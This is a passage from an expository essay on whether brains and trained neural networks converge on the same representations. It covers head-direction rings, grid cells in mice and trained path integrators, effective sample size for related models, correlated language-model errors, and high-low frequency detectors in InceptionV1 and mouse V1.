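The wiring is much freer. Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, begin with similar conditions and show that many circuits satisfy them. Some of these are really the same circuit with the neurons in a different order. One can rearrange the eight neurons so that neighbours prefer headings 135 degrees apart, and as long as each neuron keeps its connections, the ring works as before. So a circuit can be a ring without looking like one:

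| System | Layout of the cells | Connections that hold the bump |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Closed ring | Local excitation, uniform inhibition |
| Locust | Crescent, with wiring that joins the ends | Local excitation, inhibition mainly of the far side |
| Larval zebrafish | Rough circle, with contacts along a line | Probably inhibition between opposite headings |
| Rats and mice | No known ring | Unknown |
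| Trained network | None | Excitation of similar headings, inhibition of opposite ones |

Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues also had to require resistance to noise to narrow the choice of circuit. Given a limit on total activity, the most noise-resistant circuit has connection strengths that follow a cosine, as in the eight-neuron ring. Their estimate of the locust's net connections fits this closely. The fly's fits reasonably well, but its synapse counts vary so much that other shapes would fit too.

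They also suggest why insects have eight columns. Repeated cell division most easily produces powers of two, and eight is the smallest power of two that works in their model, because a circuit of four neurons splits into two unconnected pairs. Noorman and colleagues' ring of four stays connected because its uniform inhibition links all the neurons. Insects may therefore have eight columns more because the circuit needs to be robust than because eight is a strict minimum.

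Head-direction cells are in different parts of the brain in insects and vertebrates, and they excite their targets in the fly but inhibit them in the zebrafish, so separate origins are plausible. Fish and mammals, however, may share an origin. Petrucco and colleagues point out that the dorsal tegmental nucleus, the lowest region of the mammalian brain with head-direction signals, develops from the same segment of the hindbrain as the zebrafish cells. It also consists of inhibitory cells and has connections to and from the interpeduncular nucleus. If its cells also inhibit those tuned to the opposite heading, fish and mammals probably inherited the circuit from a common ancestor.

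## Place and grid cells in animals and trained networks

A small ring of cells can represent every heading, but position has two dimensions and doesn't repeat as an animal keeps walking in one direction. No brain has enough cells to dedicate one to every place the animal might reach. Mammals represent position with place cells and grid cells, and several groups have reported grid cells in artificial networks too. This would be a strong precedent for universality, because the response of a grid cell is so unusual that it is very unlikely to arise twice by chance. But neuroscientists disagree about why the artificial networks have them.

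### Which animals have them

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described them in rats in 1971. Many place cells have several spots, up to 20 according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). The spots vary in size and cluster near walls, landmarks and rewards.

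Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with input. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many points, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles over the whole floor. The pattern is called hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but each lattice is shifted by a different amount, so together they cover the floor evenly. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

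Neuroscientists have found both kinds of cell in rats, mice, bats, monkeys and humans. These animals all inherited a hippocampus and an entorhinal cortex from an early mammal, so they probably count as one evolutionary case. The tufted titmouse, a food-hiding bird, and larval zebrafish also have place cells. Birds may have inherited theirs from an ancestor they share with mammals, because the excitatory neurons of the hippocampal region are similar in all amniotes. Fish are more distant relatives, and too few species have been studied to tell whether place cells have an older common origin or evolved separately in fish. The evidence for grid cells comes from mammals.

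The lattice also depends on the space. Dorrell and Whittington report in their review that in three dimensions, grid cells seem to fire at scattered points with no regular order across the whole volume. Researchers saw this in flying bats and in rats exploring a three-dimensional space. Most theories predict a densely packed lattice in three dimensions, so the recordings count against them. One model that does predict the disorder treats a cell's firing points as particles that repel each other at short distances and attract each other slightly further apart. On a floor the particles settle into a triangular pattern, but in a volume they often jam before reaching a regular arrangement. However, this model doesn't explain why the cells of a module have shifted copies of one lattice.

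### Why shifted copies make path integration easy

To track position by path integration, the brain has to replace its current pattern of activity $g(x)$ with the pattern for the new position after each movement $\Delta x$:

$$g(x) \rightarrow g(x + \Delta x)$$

If each position has its own place cell, the active cell and the movement together determine which cell should fire next, but the animal needs a cell for every position. Cells that fire at several unrelated places can label far more positions, because each position gets its own combination of cells. But a single active cell no longer identifies the animal's position, so the brain has to learn which combination each movement leads to from the current one.

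A grid module avoids this problem. All its cells have the same lattice, so one step north from any of a cell's firing points always moves the activity to the same other cell.

An example with 60 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 59, shows how much this saves. Three modules have periods of 3, 4 and 5 positions, and the cells in each module are numbered from 0. Each cell fires at every position that leaves a remainder equal to the cell's number when divided by the module's period. In the module with period 3, for example, cell 1 fires at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on.

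| Position | Active cell, period 3 | Active cell, period 4 | Active cell, period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 19 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 47 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The same cells are active at positions 7 and 19 in the modules with periods 3 and 4, but different cells are active in the module with period 5. The combination of active cells first repeats after $3 \times 4 \times 5 = 60$ positions, so 12 grid cells can label as many positions as 60 place cells. Adding a fourth module with a period of 7 would let 19 cells label 420 positions. This code is a residue number system, and *REMI* (2025), which models how the brain plans paths, mentions a proposal that grid cells use one to encode displacements.

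To represent a move one position to the right, each module shifts its activity to the next cell, or from the last cell back to the first. This takes 12 connections, which work at every position, including places the animal has never visited.

The number of positions the code can distinguish depends on the choice of periods. Modules with periods of 2, 4 and 6 also use 12 cells, but their combinations repeat after only 12 positions. The code is also fragile. If the module with period 3 slips by one cell at position 7, the three modules together indicate position 47. An animal that knows it is somewhere between 0 and 11 can detect this mistake because 47 is out of range, so leaving some of the code's capacity unused can protect against errors.

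The leading account of how the brain does this treats each module as a two-dimensional version of a ring attractor. Some cells in the entorhinal cortex fire only when the animal is at a lattice point and facing a particular way, and they push the activity along as the fly's turn cells do. Dorrell and Whittington cite estimates of the connections, based on the timing of impulses, that match this shifted pattern. In an experiment they also describe, removing one type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex in mice disrupted the grid cells and made the mice worse at path integration, but left other spatially tuned cells intact.

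### Efficient coding of position alone

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are not simply the most efficient code for position. If they were, the first view of universality would explain them as it explains edge detectors. In one group of models, the code must have similar patterns of activity for nearby positions and different ones for distant positions, with no negative firing rates. With plenty of neurons, the best such code consists of place cells.

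Other models do produce hexagonal lattices, by rewarding activity that varies at one spatial frequency. But these lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, a split nobody has seen in animals.

Dorrell and Whittington explain why a code for position alone gains nothing from aligned lattices. A grid cell responds identically at two places one lattice step apart. If every cell in the module has the same lattice, the whole module responds identically at both places. Rotating or stretching some of the lattices would let the cells together distinguish the two places. Alignment makes path integration easy, but it makes a code for position alone more ambiguous.

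### Adding path integration

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, put the requirement into an equation. For each movement there must be one matrix, a table of connection strengths, that updates the activity correctly wherever the animal is:

$$g(x + \Delta x) = T(\Delta x)\,g(x)$$

This restricts the code to a limited set of waves. Two neurons whose activities are the sine and cosine of an angle satisfy the equation, because each turn corresponds to a fixed rotation of the pair. Every wave needs such a pair, so $N$ neurons can represent fewer than $N/2$ frequencies.

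Firing rates can't be negative, but a wave is below zero for half of each cycle. A neuron can add a constant to lift the whole wave, but constant firing uses energy and doesn't help to distinguish positions. Adding a second wave can raise the peak and reduce the constant needed. For example, $\cos\theta$ runs from $-1$ to 1, while $\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\theta$ runs from $-0.75$ to 1.5. Each neuron therefore does best with a family of related waves, which together form a lattice. The population has only a few frequencies to share, and shifting a lattice doesn't change its frequencies. The neurons can therefore all have good lattices if they use shifted copies of the same one, with the same axes.

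The grid is triangular rather than square because a hexagonal arrangement fits the most frequencies into the useful band. Waves coarser than this band barely change over the area the animal uses, and finer waves separate places it doesn't need to tell apart.

### Why there are several modules

This reasoning gives one module. Whether more appear depends on how the model scores the difference between two patterns of activity. If the score is the squared distance between them, moving two patterns from 4 units apart to 5 earns 9 points, while moving two identical patterns 1 unit apart earns 1. The best code then pushes apart positions that were already easy to tell apart and leaves others confused. Dorrell and colleagues instead minimise

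$$L = \iint e^{-\|g(x) - g(x')\|^2/2\sigma^2}\;\chi(x,x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx'$$

Here $p$ is how often the animal visits a position, and $\chi$ gives more weight to pairs of positions that are far apart. The exponential is 1 when two patterns are identical and close to 0 once they are several $\sigma$ apart. With $\sigma = 1$, moving two identical patterns 1 unit apart lowers the exponential by 0.39, but moving them from 4 units apart to 5 lowers it by only 0.0003. The code therefore improves most by separating positions that still have similar patterns, and a second module with a different spacing separates many of them. The model predicts that the spacings of different modules should not be in simple ratios, for the same reason that periods of 2, 4 and 6 worked badly on the line.

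A brain can use such a code only if it decodes it nonlinearly. In the example on the line, a neuron that adds up the three cells for position 7 receives 3 units of input there, but it also receives 2 units at position 19. It needs a threshold between 2 and 3 to fire at position 7 alone. Dorrell and Whittington summarise the best codes when neurons are scarce:

| What the code has to do | Linear score | Nonlinear score |
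|---|---|---|
| Represent position | place cells | place cells that fire at several scattered points |
| Represent position and allow path integration | one module of grid cells | several modules of grid cells |

When there are more neurons than positions, place cells are best in all four cases, so the need to integrate movement isn't enough to explain grid cells. Grid cells also depend on a shortage of neurons, on firing rates that can't be negative and on how other neurons read the code.

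### Lattices in trained networks

The theory above specifies the best code directly. Another approach is to train a network on path integration and examine its units. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's $x$ and $y$ coordinates from its speed and direction. They also penalised high activity and large weights during training.

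Some units in the trained networks developed lattice-shaped firing patterns. Others responded near a wall or along parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular patterns. Units tuned to walls appeared early in training, and units with lattices appeared later. The order is similar in rats, whose border cells are present about two weeks after birth and whose grid cells mature at about four weeks.

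The lattices in Cueva and Wei's trained networks followed the shape of the arena and tended to be rectangular in a square one, whereas rats usually have triangular lattices even in square rooms. The networks' lattices also repeated only a few times. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have been in rooms of several shapes, and proposed raising rats in a single square room to see whether their grids become square.

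In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network whose output layer imitated place cells. They concluded that grid-like patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". The patterns appeared in a layer after the recurrent one, and training randomly switched off a large share of that layer's units at each step (dropout). Ben Sorscher and colleagues objected that these hexagonal patterns were no more regular than smoothed random noise.

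Sorscher's group then offered its own explanation, first in 2019 and at greater length in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues). The group trained recurrent networks whose units could not have negative activity and found clearly hexagonal grids, but it had also changed the output the networks had to learn.

### Difference-of-Gaussian readouts

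Banino's network had to reproduce place cells with Gaussian fields, each centred on one spot. Sorscher and colleagues used a difference of Gaussians, in which a wider, shallower hump is subtracted from a narrow one. The simulated place cell is then active at its own spot, and falls below its resting level in a ring around it. Along a line, the target is

$$P(x) = e^{-x^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

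and its strength at spatial frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$\sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha\,\sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

The table gives this strength for a narrow hump of width $\sigma_E = 1$ and a surround twice as wide.

| Frequency $k$ | Gaussian alone ($\alpha = 0$) | Balanced surround ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Surround of equal height ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
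| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A network that learns to reproduce such targets favours the frequency at which they are strongest in magnitude. For a Gaussian, that frequency is zero, which means uniform activity. With the balanced surround, it is close to 1, so the network favours waves of one length. The same mathematics describes how some waves of orientation preference outgrow others in models of cortical maps.

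On a floor, waves of that length can run in any direction, and the requirement that activity can't be negative affects how they combine. Two equal waves at right angles make a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of $-2$. Three equal waves at 60 degrees to one another make a hexagonal lattice with peaks of 3 and troughs of only $-1.5$, so a smaller constant level of firing keeps the hexagonal pattern above zero.

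The surround therefore does much of the work, and its width sets the spacing of the grid. Real place cells don't have one.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often training networks on path integration alone produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the type of network, the training algorithm, the required output and many other settings. They counted a network as having learned path integration if its position error was less than 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold on the standard measure of how grid-like a pattern is.

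Nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned to track position, and only about 10 per cent of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute, where Ila Fiete works. That percentage depends on which settings the researchers tried, and they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. The effect of the required output is more informative:

| Required output | Grid-like units |
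|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ coordinates | no |
| Distance and angle from a fixed point | no |
| Place cells with Gaussian fields | no |
| Place cells with a surround, all of one width and with one field each | yes, for some settings |
| Place cells with a surround, with varied widths and several fields each | no |

Networks of every kind learned to track position. The last row is the most damaging, because real place cells have varied widths and several fields. The first row conflicts with Cueva and Wei, who found lattices with coordinates as the output, but their different training algorithm may explain this.

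Even the networks with grids lacked important features of the brain's grid cells. Almost every run produced a single module, and its spacing grew with the width chosen for the simulated place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the earlier papers described a difference of Gaussians of equal height, while the code used a difference of softmaxes. The softmax version divides each Gaussian by the sum over all the place cells before subtracting, which makes the surround shallower. When they trained networks on the function in the papers, no grids appeared, as expected from the last column of the frequency table.

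### Replies and counter-replies

*When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022), the criticised group's reply, argues that the new results fit its theory because hexagonal grids appeared exactly where the theory predicted them.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that this theory is about the targets rather than path integration. Networks with no recurrence and no information about movement develop the same lattices if they learn to reproduce the same targets. The paper also reported that the theory's predictions are unreliable. In a dense search of the settings where the theory predicts that a difference of Gaussians should produce grids, one run did as well as the difference of softmaxes, but two others with the same settings and different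 random starting weights did badly.

The two sides also disagreed about how much grids depend on the width of the simulated place cells. In the 2022 experiments, networks formed grids reliably at a width of 12 centimetres but not at 11 or 13. Sorscher's group reported grids across that range in larger networks. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their search with networks of the larger size, at widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, and again found that grids depended closely on the width.

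Sorscher's group had also released a program that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets. The lattices disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or the training algorithm, although the network still tracked position just as well. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

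Dorrell and Whittington don't think the sensitivity to settings is a fatal problem, because the brain could have the right settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. But they also argue that networks reliably learn grid cells when training requires path integration, a precise code for position, and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. Schaeffer's group itself trained networks with such a combination of objectives, without place-cell targets, and obtained several grid-cell modules with aligned axes.

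The two sides agree more than their exchanges suggest. Training on path integration alone doesn't produce grid cells, as the 11,000 networks show, but adding the right constraints does. However, several of those constraints, such as a rule that equal distances on the floor should correspond to equal distances between patterns of activity, came from researchers who already knew what grid cells look like.

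*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour even in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. This could mean that grids are useful for much more than navigation, or that the usual measures of grid-likeness are too generous, since they can give a high score to a single triangular blob that never repeats.

Predicting recordings from brains is no safer. Networks with the difference-of-softmaxes output predicted the activity of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice did, although such networks have few grid cells and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the fitting method is responsible, because a network whose units vary in many independent ways gives it more to work with. They measured this variety with the participation ratio,

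$$\frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}$$

where the $\lambda_r$ are the amounts of variance along each independent direction of activity. If all the variance lies along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if it is spread equally over ten, the ratio is 10. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse neurons better. Separate studies of vision in macaques and hearing in people found the same relationship.

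### Tracking position without the grid cells

Even when a trained network develops convincing grid cells, they may not do the path integration that grid cells appear to do in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies that tested this in standard recurrent networks and found that the networks could still track position without their grid cells. Band-like cells, which fire along parallel stripes across the floor, seemed to do the tracking instead.

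A later study explains that the network splits the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. For each of two directions, a ring attractor adds up movement along that direction. Each cell in the ring ignores movement at right angles to that direction, so its activity forms bands. The network then combines the bands into grid cells because its training rewards activity at the frequency of a grid. No trained network has yet been shown to use the mechanism inferred in the brain, where cells tuned to both position and direction move the activity around a module.

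Grid cells in mice and in the trained network both fire in hexagonal lattices with aligned axes, but removing them impairs position tracking only in mice. A researcher who compared only the firing patterns might conclude that the two systems share a circuit. The comparison is not exact, because removing a receptor from part of a mouse's brain is a cruder intervention than deleting chosen units. Some recordings from rodents also contain band-like cells, although Cueva and Wei note that their bands are less clear than those in the network.

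The task may determine the overall form of the activity more strongly than it determines the responses of individual cells. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Principle of Isomorphism* that path integration on a flat surface leads to activity that forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, much as tracking a heading leads to a loop. A grid module's activity repeats after one period in each of two directions, and these two cycles together make a torus. Recordings from grid modules have this form. The argument assumes that firing rates have a limit, that the code has no edges, and that a step north followed by a step east leads to the same pattern as the two steps in reverse order. Place cells that cover a single room need not satisfy the assumption that the code has no edges.

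Constraining a network's activity to a torus does not guarantee hexagonal firing fields. Xu and colleagues built a network with this constraint and varied the torus's size. Hexagonal fields appeared only at intermediate sizes. Smaller tori gave diffuse fields, and larger ones gave squarer lattices.

Models that start from a proposed circuit have a better record of predicting grid cell behavior than trained networks. Attractor models implied that the firing of two grid cells in a module should keep the same relationship in every room and even during sleep, and later recordings confirmed it. The trained networks reproduced a lattice known since 2005, and in several cases the modellers had built its spacing into the training target. Modellers could make a riskier prediction by training networks to navigate in three dimensions, without adjusting the targets to fit the scattered firing points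 found in bats.

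## Are trained networks independent cases?

Training many networks doesn't by itself produce many independent cases. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, but all of them learned in the same simulated arena. Ten species that inherited a trait from one ancestor count as a single case of that trait evolving. To count networks the same way, we need to know what ancestry means for them.

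### What networks can share

Some networks do descend from others. In fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model on new material, so the new model starts with everything the old one learned. In distillation, they train a model on another model's outputs, and it picks up the other's behaviour, and perhaps its features, without receiving any of its weights.

Networks that start from random weights can still have a lot in common. Many language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and many image classifiers learn from ImageNet. Two language models may use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. Most developers also choose from a few architectures and optimizers, the latter being the rules that use errors to adjust the weights.

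| What two networks share | Closest biological counterpart | How to remove the link |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of an earlier model | a common ancestor | start from new random weights |
| Another model's outputs as training material | young animals that copy the same adult | leave out text written by models |
| Web text or photographs | the same habitat | collect data from another source |
| Architecture and tokenizer | the same body plan and senses | use a different design |
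| Optimizer | the same rules of growth | use a different training rule |
| Random starting weights | the same embryo | draw new random numbers |

Networks resemble lineages related by descent only when one inherits another's weights or learns to copy its outputs. Two networks trained on the same web text from separate random weights are more like lineages that evolved separately in the same habitat. If both form the same feature, training on that text probably favours it, but this doesn't show whether the feature would form with different training data.

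### Counting species and counting models

*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) showed that shared ancestry can greatly inflate a count of independent cases. Suppose a biologist plots brain size against body size for 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. Within each group, the two sizes are unrelated. But the groups separated long ago and now differ in both sizes, so the plot of all 40 species shows a trend that is significant by a standard test. The trend comes only from the difference between the two group averages, and any two points lie on a straight line. Felsenstein calculated that such a plot contains closer to 3 independent points than 40.

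Random sampling doesn't make related cases independent. If two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species, a random sample of 50 from the 200 still contains effectively two independent cases.

The same reasoning applies to ten language models trained on one crawl, a copy of part of the web that a program collects by following links. Suppose researchers measure how strongly each model represents some feature and want to estimate the average for models trained on any crawl. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two models' values that comes from sharing a crawl. If the values have a variance of 1, the average of $n$ of them has a variance of $(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. An average of $m$ independent values has a variance of $1/m$, so the $n$ models are worth

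$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Ten models are worth | A hundred models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The value never rises above $1/\rho$, however many models researchers add. The ten models do provide ten separate tests of a narrower claim, that the feature forms when models are trained on this text from different random starting weights.

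Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond almost immediately to natural selection in the current environment. A species' history leaves no trace in such a trait, so each species can count as an independent case. A network trained from random weights comes close to this, since it inherits no weights from a predecessor. But ten networks trained on the same web crawl sample only one environment, so comparing them can't show how a feature depends on the training data.

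Felsenstein's solution was to compare close relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so the differences within separate pairs are independent. Eight species in four pairs give four such differences, and comparing the averages of the pairs gives three more. Researchers could do the same with networks by training two models that differ only in their data, then repeating the comparison with another architecture and two other collections of text.

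The method needs an accurate family tree. *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019) reprints an anonymous review that called the method "a very unsatisfactory solution" because biologists' data would usually fall short of what it required. Abundant molecular data later made good trees available, and the paper that introduced the method became the second most cited in its journal's history. For commercial language models, the tree is often missing because many companies don't disclose what they trained their models on.

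Huey and colleagues also describe how the lack of a baseline misled early researchers. These researchers thought several abilities of the Galápagos marine iguana were adaptations to diving, but later studies of iguanas that don't dive showed that many of these abilities were common throughout the family. Similarly, a feature that seems to come from a network's task may also appear in networks trained on other tasks, or in untrained ones.

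### Correlated errors among language models

Accurate models agree on many answers simply because the answers are right, so their mistakes are a better sign of dependence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the results of two public leaderboards for multiple-choice questions:

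| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement measured | 42% | 60% |
| Pairs of models that agree more than chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Some of the dependence is easy to trace. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extends a text model to handle images, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 per cent of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Public announcements may therefore not reveal which models are closely related.

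Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributes. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only about 2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than an average pair. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

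That result could mean that better models are converging on the same representation of the world, as Huh and colleagues predict, or that they learned from more of the same text. The factors that Kim and colleagues report don't include how much training text two models share, so their estimates can't distinguish these explanations. The comparison with chance also exaggerates the agreement, because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely. A mistake in the answer key would make two models that are both right look as if they shared an error. The estimates also measure only the models' answers, and two models can give the same answer while computing it differently.

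Spiro (2026) summarises a related study of his own in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*. He asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging the three is about as informative as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters. The models also erred on the same topics as people had before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing. In that case, the people who wrote the text are a shared ancestor of the models.

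### Inventions that several groups made

Architectures might seem to provide better evidence of convergence, because different groups designed them for different purposes. Spiro lists 14 architectural traits, each of which he counts as invented independently by three to five research groups. He counts five inventions each of attention (which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input), normalisation (which rescales a layer's activity to a standard range) and gating (which lets one signal control how much of another gets through). When he counts only inventions with no shared authors and in different fields of application, each still has four.

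But researchers who have never written a paper together still read each other's work. A specialist in image recognition who has read about attention in translation software can apply it to images without working with its inventors. Similarly, bacteria pass genes between lineages, so two distant species can carry the same gene without having evolved it twice. Spiro acknowledges the problem and treats his counts as upper bounds. A stricter count would need evidence that each group worked without knowledge of the others, such as papers that appeared at nearly the same time and cite different sources.

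The list also includes only traits invented at least three times. Without a count of traits invented only once, it can't show how common convergence is. Spiro calculates that convergence is about 50,000 times as intense among AI architectures as in biology, but he divides by the number of lineages, which is about 20 major research groups for AI and millions of species for biology. The resulting figure gives little information about how many good designs exist.

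Even a reliable count would cover engineers' choices rather than the results of training, which are what universality is about. Shared architectures matter here mainly because they are another reason networks are alike before training begins.

### Likeness that came with the design

Comparisons between networks and brains avoid most of these links, since animals don't learn from ImageNet labels or inherit a network's weights. The one remaining link is that convolutional networks were inspired by neuroscientists' view that neurons in higher visual areas combine simpler detectors from earlier stages, as Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

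A convolutional network has small receptive fields that grow from layer to layer because its designers built it that way. If a study finds that receptive fields also grow along a monkey's visual pathway, or that early layers resemble early visual areas more than late layers do, part of the match was there before training. The filters do come from training, but edge detectors are also weak evidence of convergence, because training on a single photograph is enough to produce them. A shared feature that nobody expected would be a better test.

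### High-low frequency detectors

Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors, first found in artificial neural networks, might also exist in animals. Finding them there would be the kind of evidence for universality that Olah and colleagues hoped for.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1. Images generated to excite the neurons had fine texture on one side and coarse pattern on the other. Many of the photographs that excited them most showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed a change of texture with no boundary between objects. In artificial patterns, each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees.

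The circuit behind them is simple. The layer before contains one group of neurons that respond to fine detail and another that respond to coarse detail, both largely regardless of orientation. A detector that prefers fine detail on the left takes positive input from the fine group on the left and negative input from it on the right. For the coarse group the signs are reversed. If $H$ and $L$ are the activities of the fine and coarse groups, and all the weights have the same size, the total is

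$$(H_{\text{left}} - H_{\text{right}}) + (L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{left}})$$

and the neuron replaces a negative total with zero.

| Left side | Right side | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | coarse | 2 | 2 |
| coarse | fine | −2 | 0 |
| fine | fine | 0 | 0 |
| coarse | coarse | 0 | 0 |
| fine | blank | 1 | 1 |

Arranging the same two groups at another angle gives a detector for another orientation. Schubert and colleagues found the two groups by mathematically splitting the table of weights into a few simple parts, and they found them the same way in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network. In the networks where they compared positions, the detectors lay between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. The next layer of InceptionV1 uses them mainly to find the boundaries of objects, and often ignores which side has the fine detail.

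These networks are separate lineages only in a weak sense. All of them are convolutional, and most learned from ImageNet. The detectors also suit photographs unusually well, because photographers focus on their subject and blur the background. Schubert and colleagues found possible examples in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, but people took those photographs too. From the networks alone, one couldn't rule out that the feature reflects how cameras work and how people use them.

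### The same contrast in mouse V1

Ding and colleagues found these detectors while studying how much an image can change before a mouse's V1 neuron stops responding to it. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses. On new photographs, the median noise-corrected correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

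They then used these models to generate the image that should excite each neuron most, along with 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to evoke at least 85 per cent of the response to that best image. On the second day, they showed the images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction.

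For many neurons the 20 images had a two-part structure. One part of the receptive field responded well to any piece of a preferred texture, and the other only to one fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it, which evoked 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images. Images that filled the whole field with texture evoked 31 per cent. In the living animal, removing the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74 per cent, and removing the texture part reduced it to 33 per cent.

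In about three quarters of 1,200 neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part did. Ding and colleagues compare this with the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks and suggest that both kinds of system may use the feature to detect boundaries.

The University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026) quotes a co-author, Alexander Ecker, as saying that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The experiments support him on the two-part structure. The evidence that a difference in frequency drives the neurons is less direct, because Ding and colleagues tested this only in the models. They filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with striped patterns, and 99 per cent of the modelled neurons preferred images that contained a boundary. The preferred boundary was a difference in frequency alone for 39 per cent of the neurons, and in both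 frequency and orientation for 38 per cent.

Because a network was used to study the mouse, the two sides of the comparison may not be fully independent. The models were convolutional, and the photographs came from ImageNet, which InceptionV1 was also trained on. However, the models were trained to predict the recorded activity of mouse neurons rather than labels, a different model architecture produced similar images, and the images worked in real mice, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the match.

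The match is also less exact than the shared description suggests. The two groups of neurons that feed InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine or coarse detail in general, while the coarse part of a mouse neuron's receptive field usually requires a particular pattern. InceptionV1 has a small family of specialised neurons, whereas most of the mouse V1 neurons sampled show the preference. Evidence from mice alone also doesn't show how widespread the feature is across species. Ding and colleagues leave other species, including primates, to future work, though they note that people also tend to see the more finely patterned side of a boundary as the object.

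Even so, this is better evidence for universality than any number of additional ImageNet classifiers would be. Mice don't learn from photographs or sort them into categories, so neither a photographer's use of focus nor the labelling task explains their neurons' preference. But both systems process scenes with textured objects, and both can use information about where an object ends.

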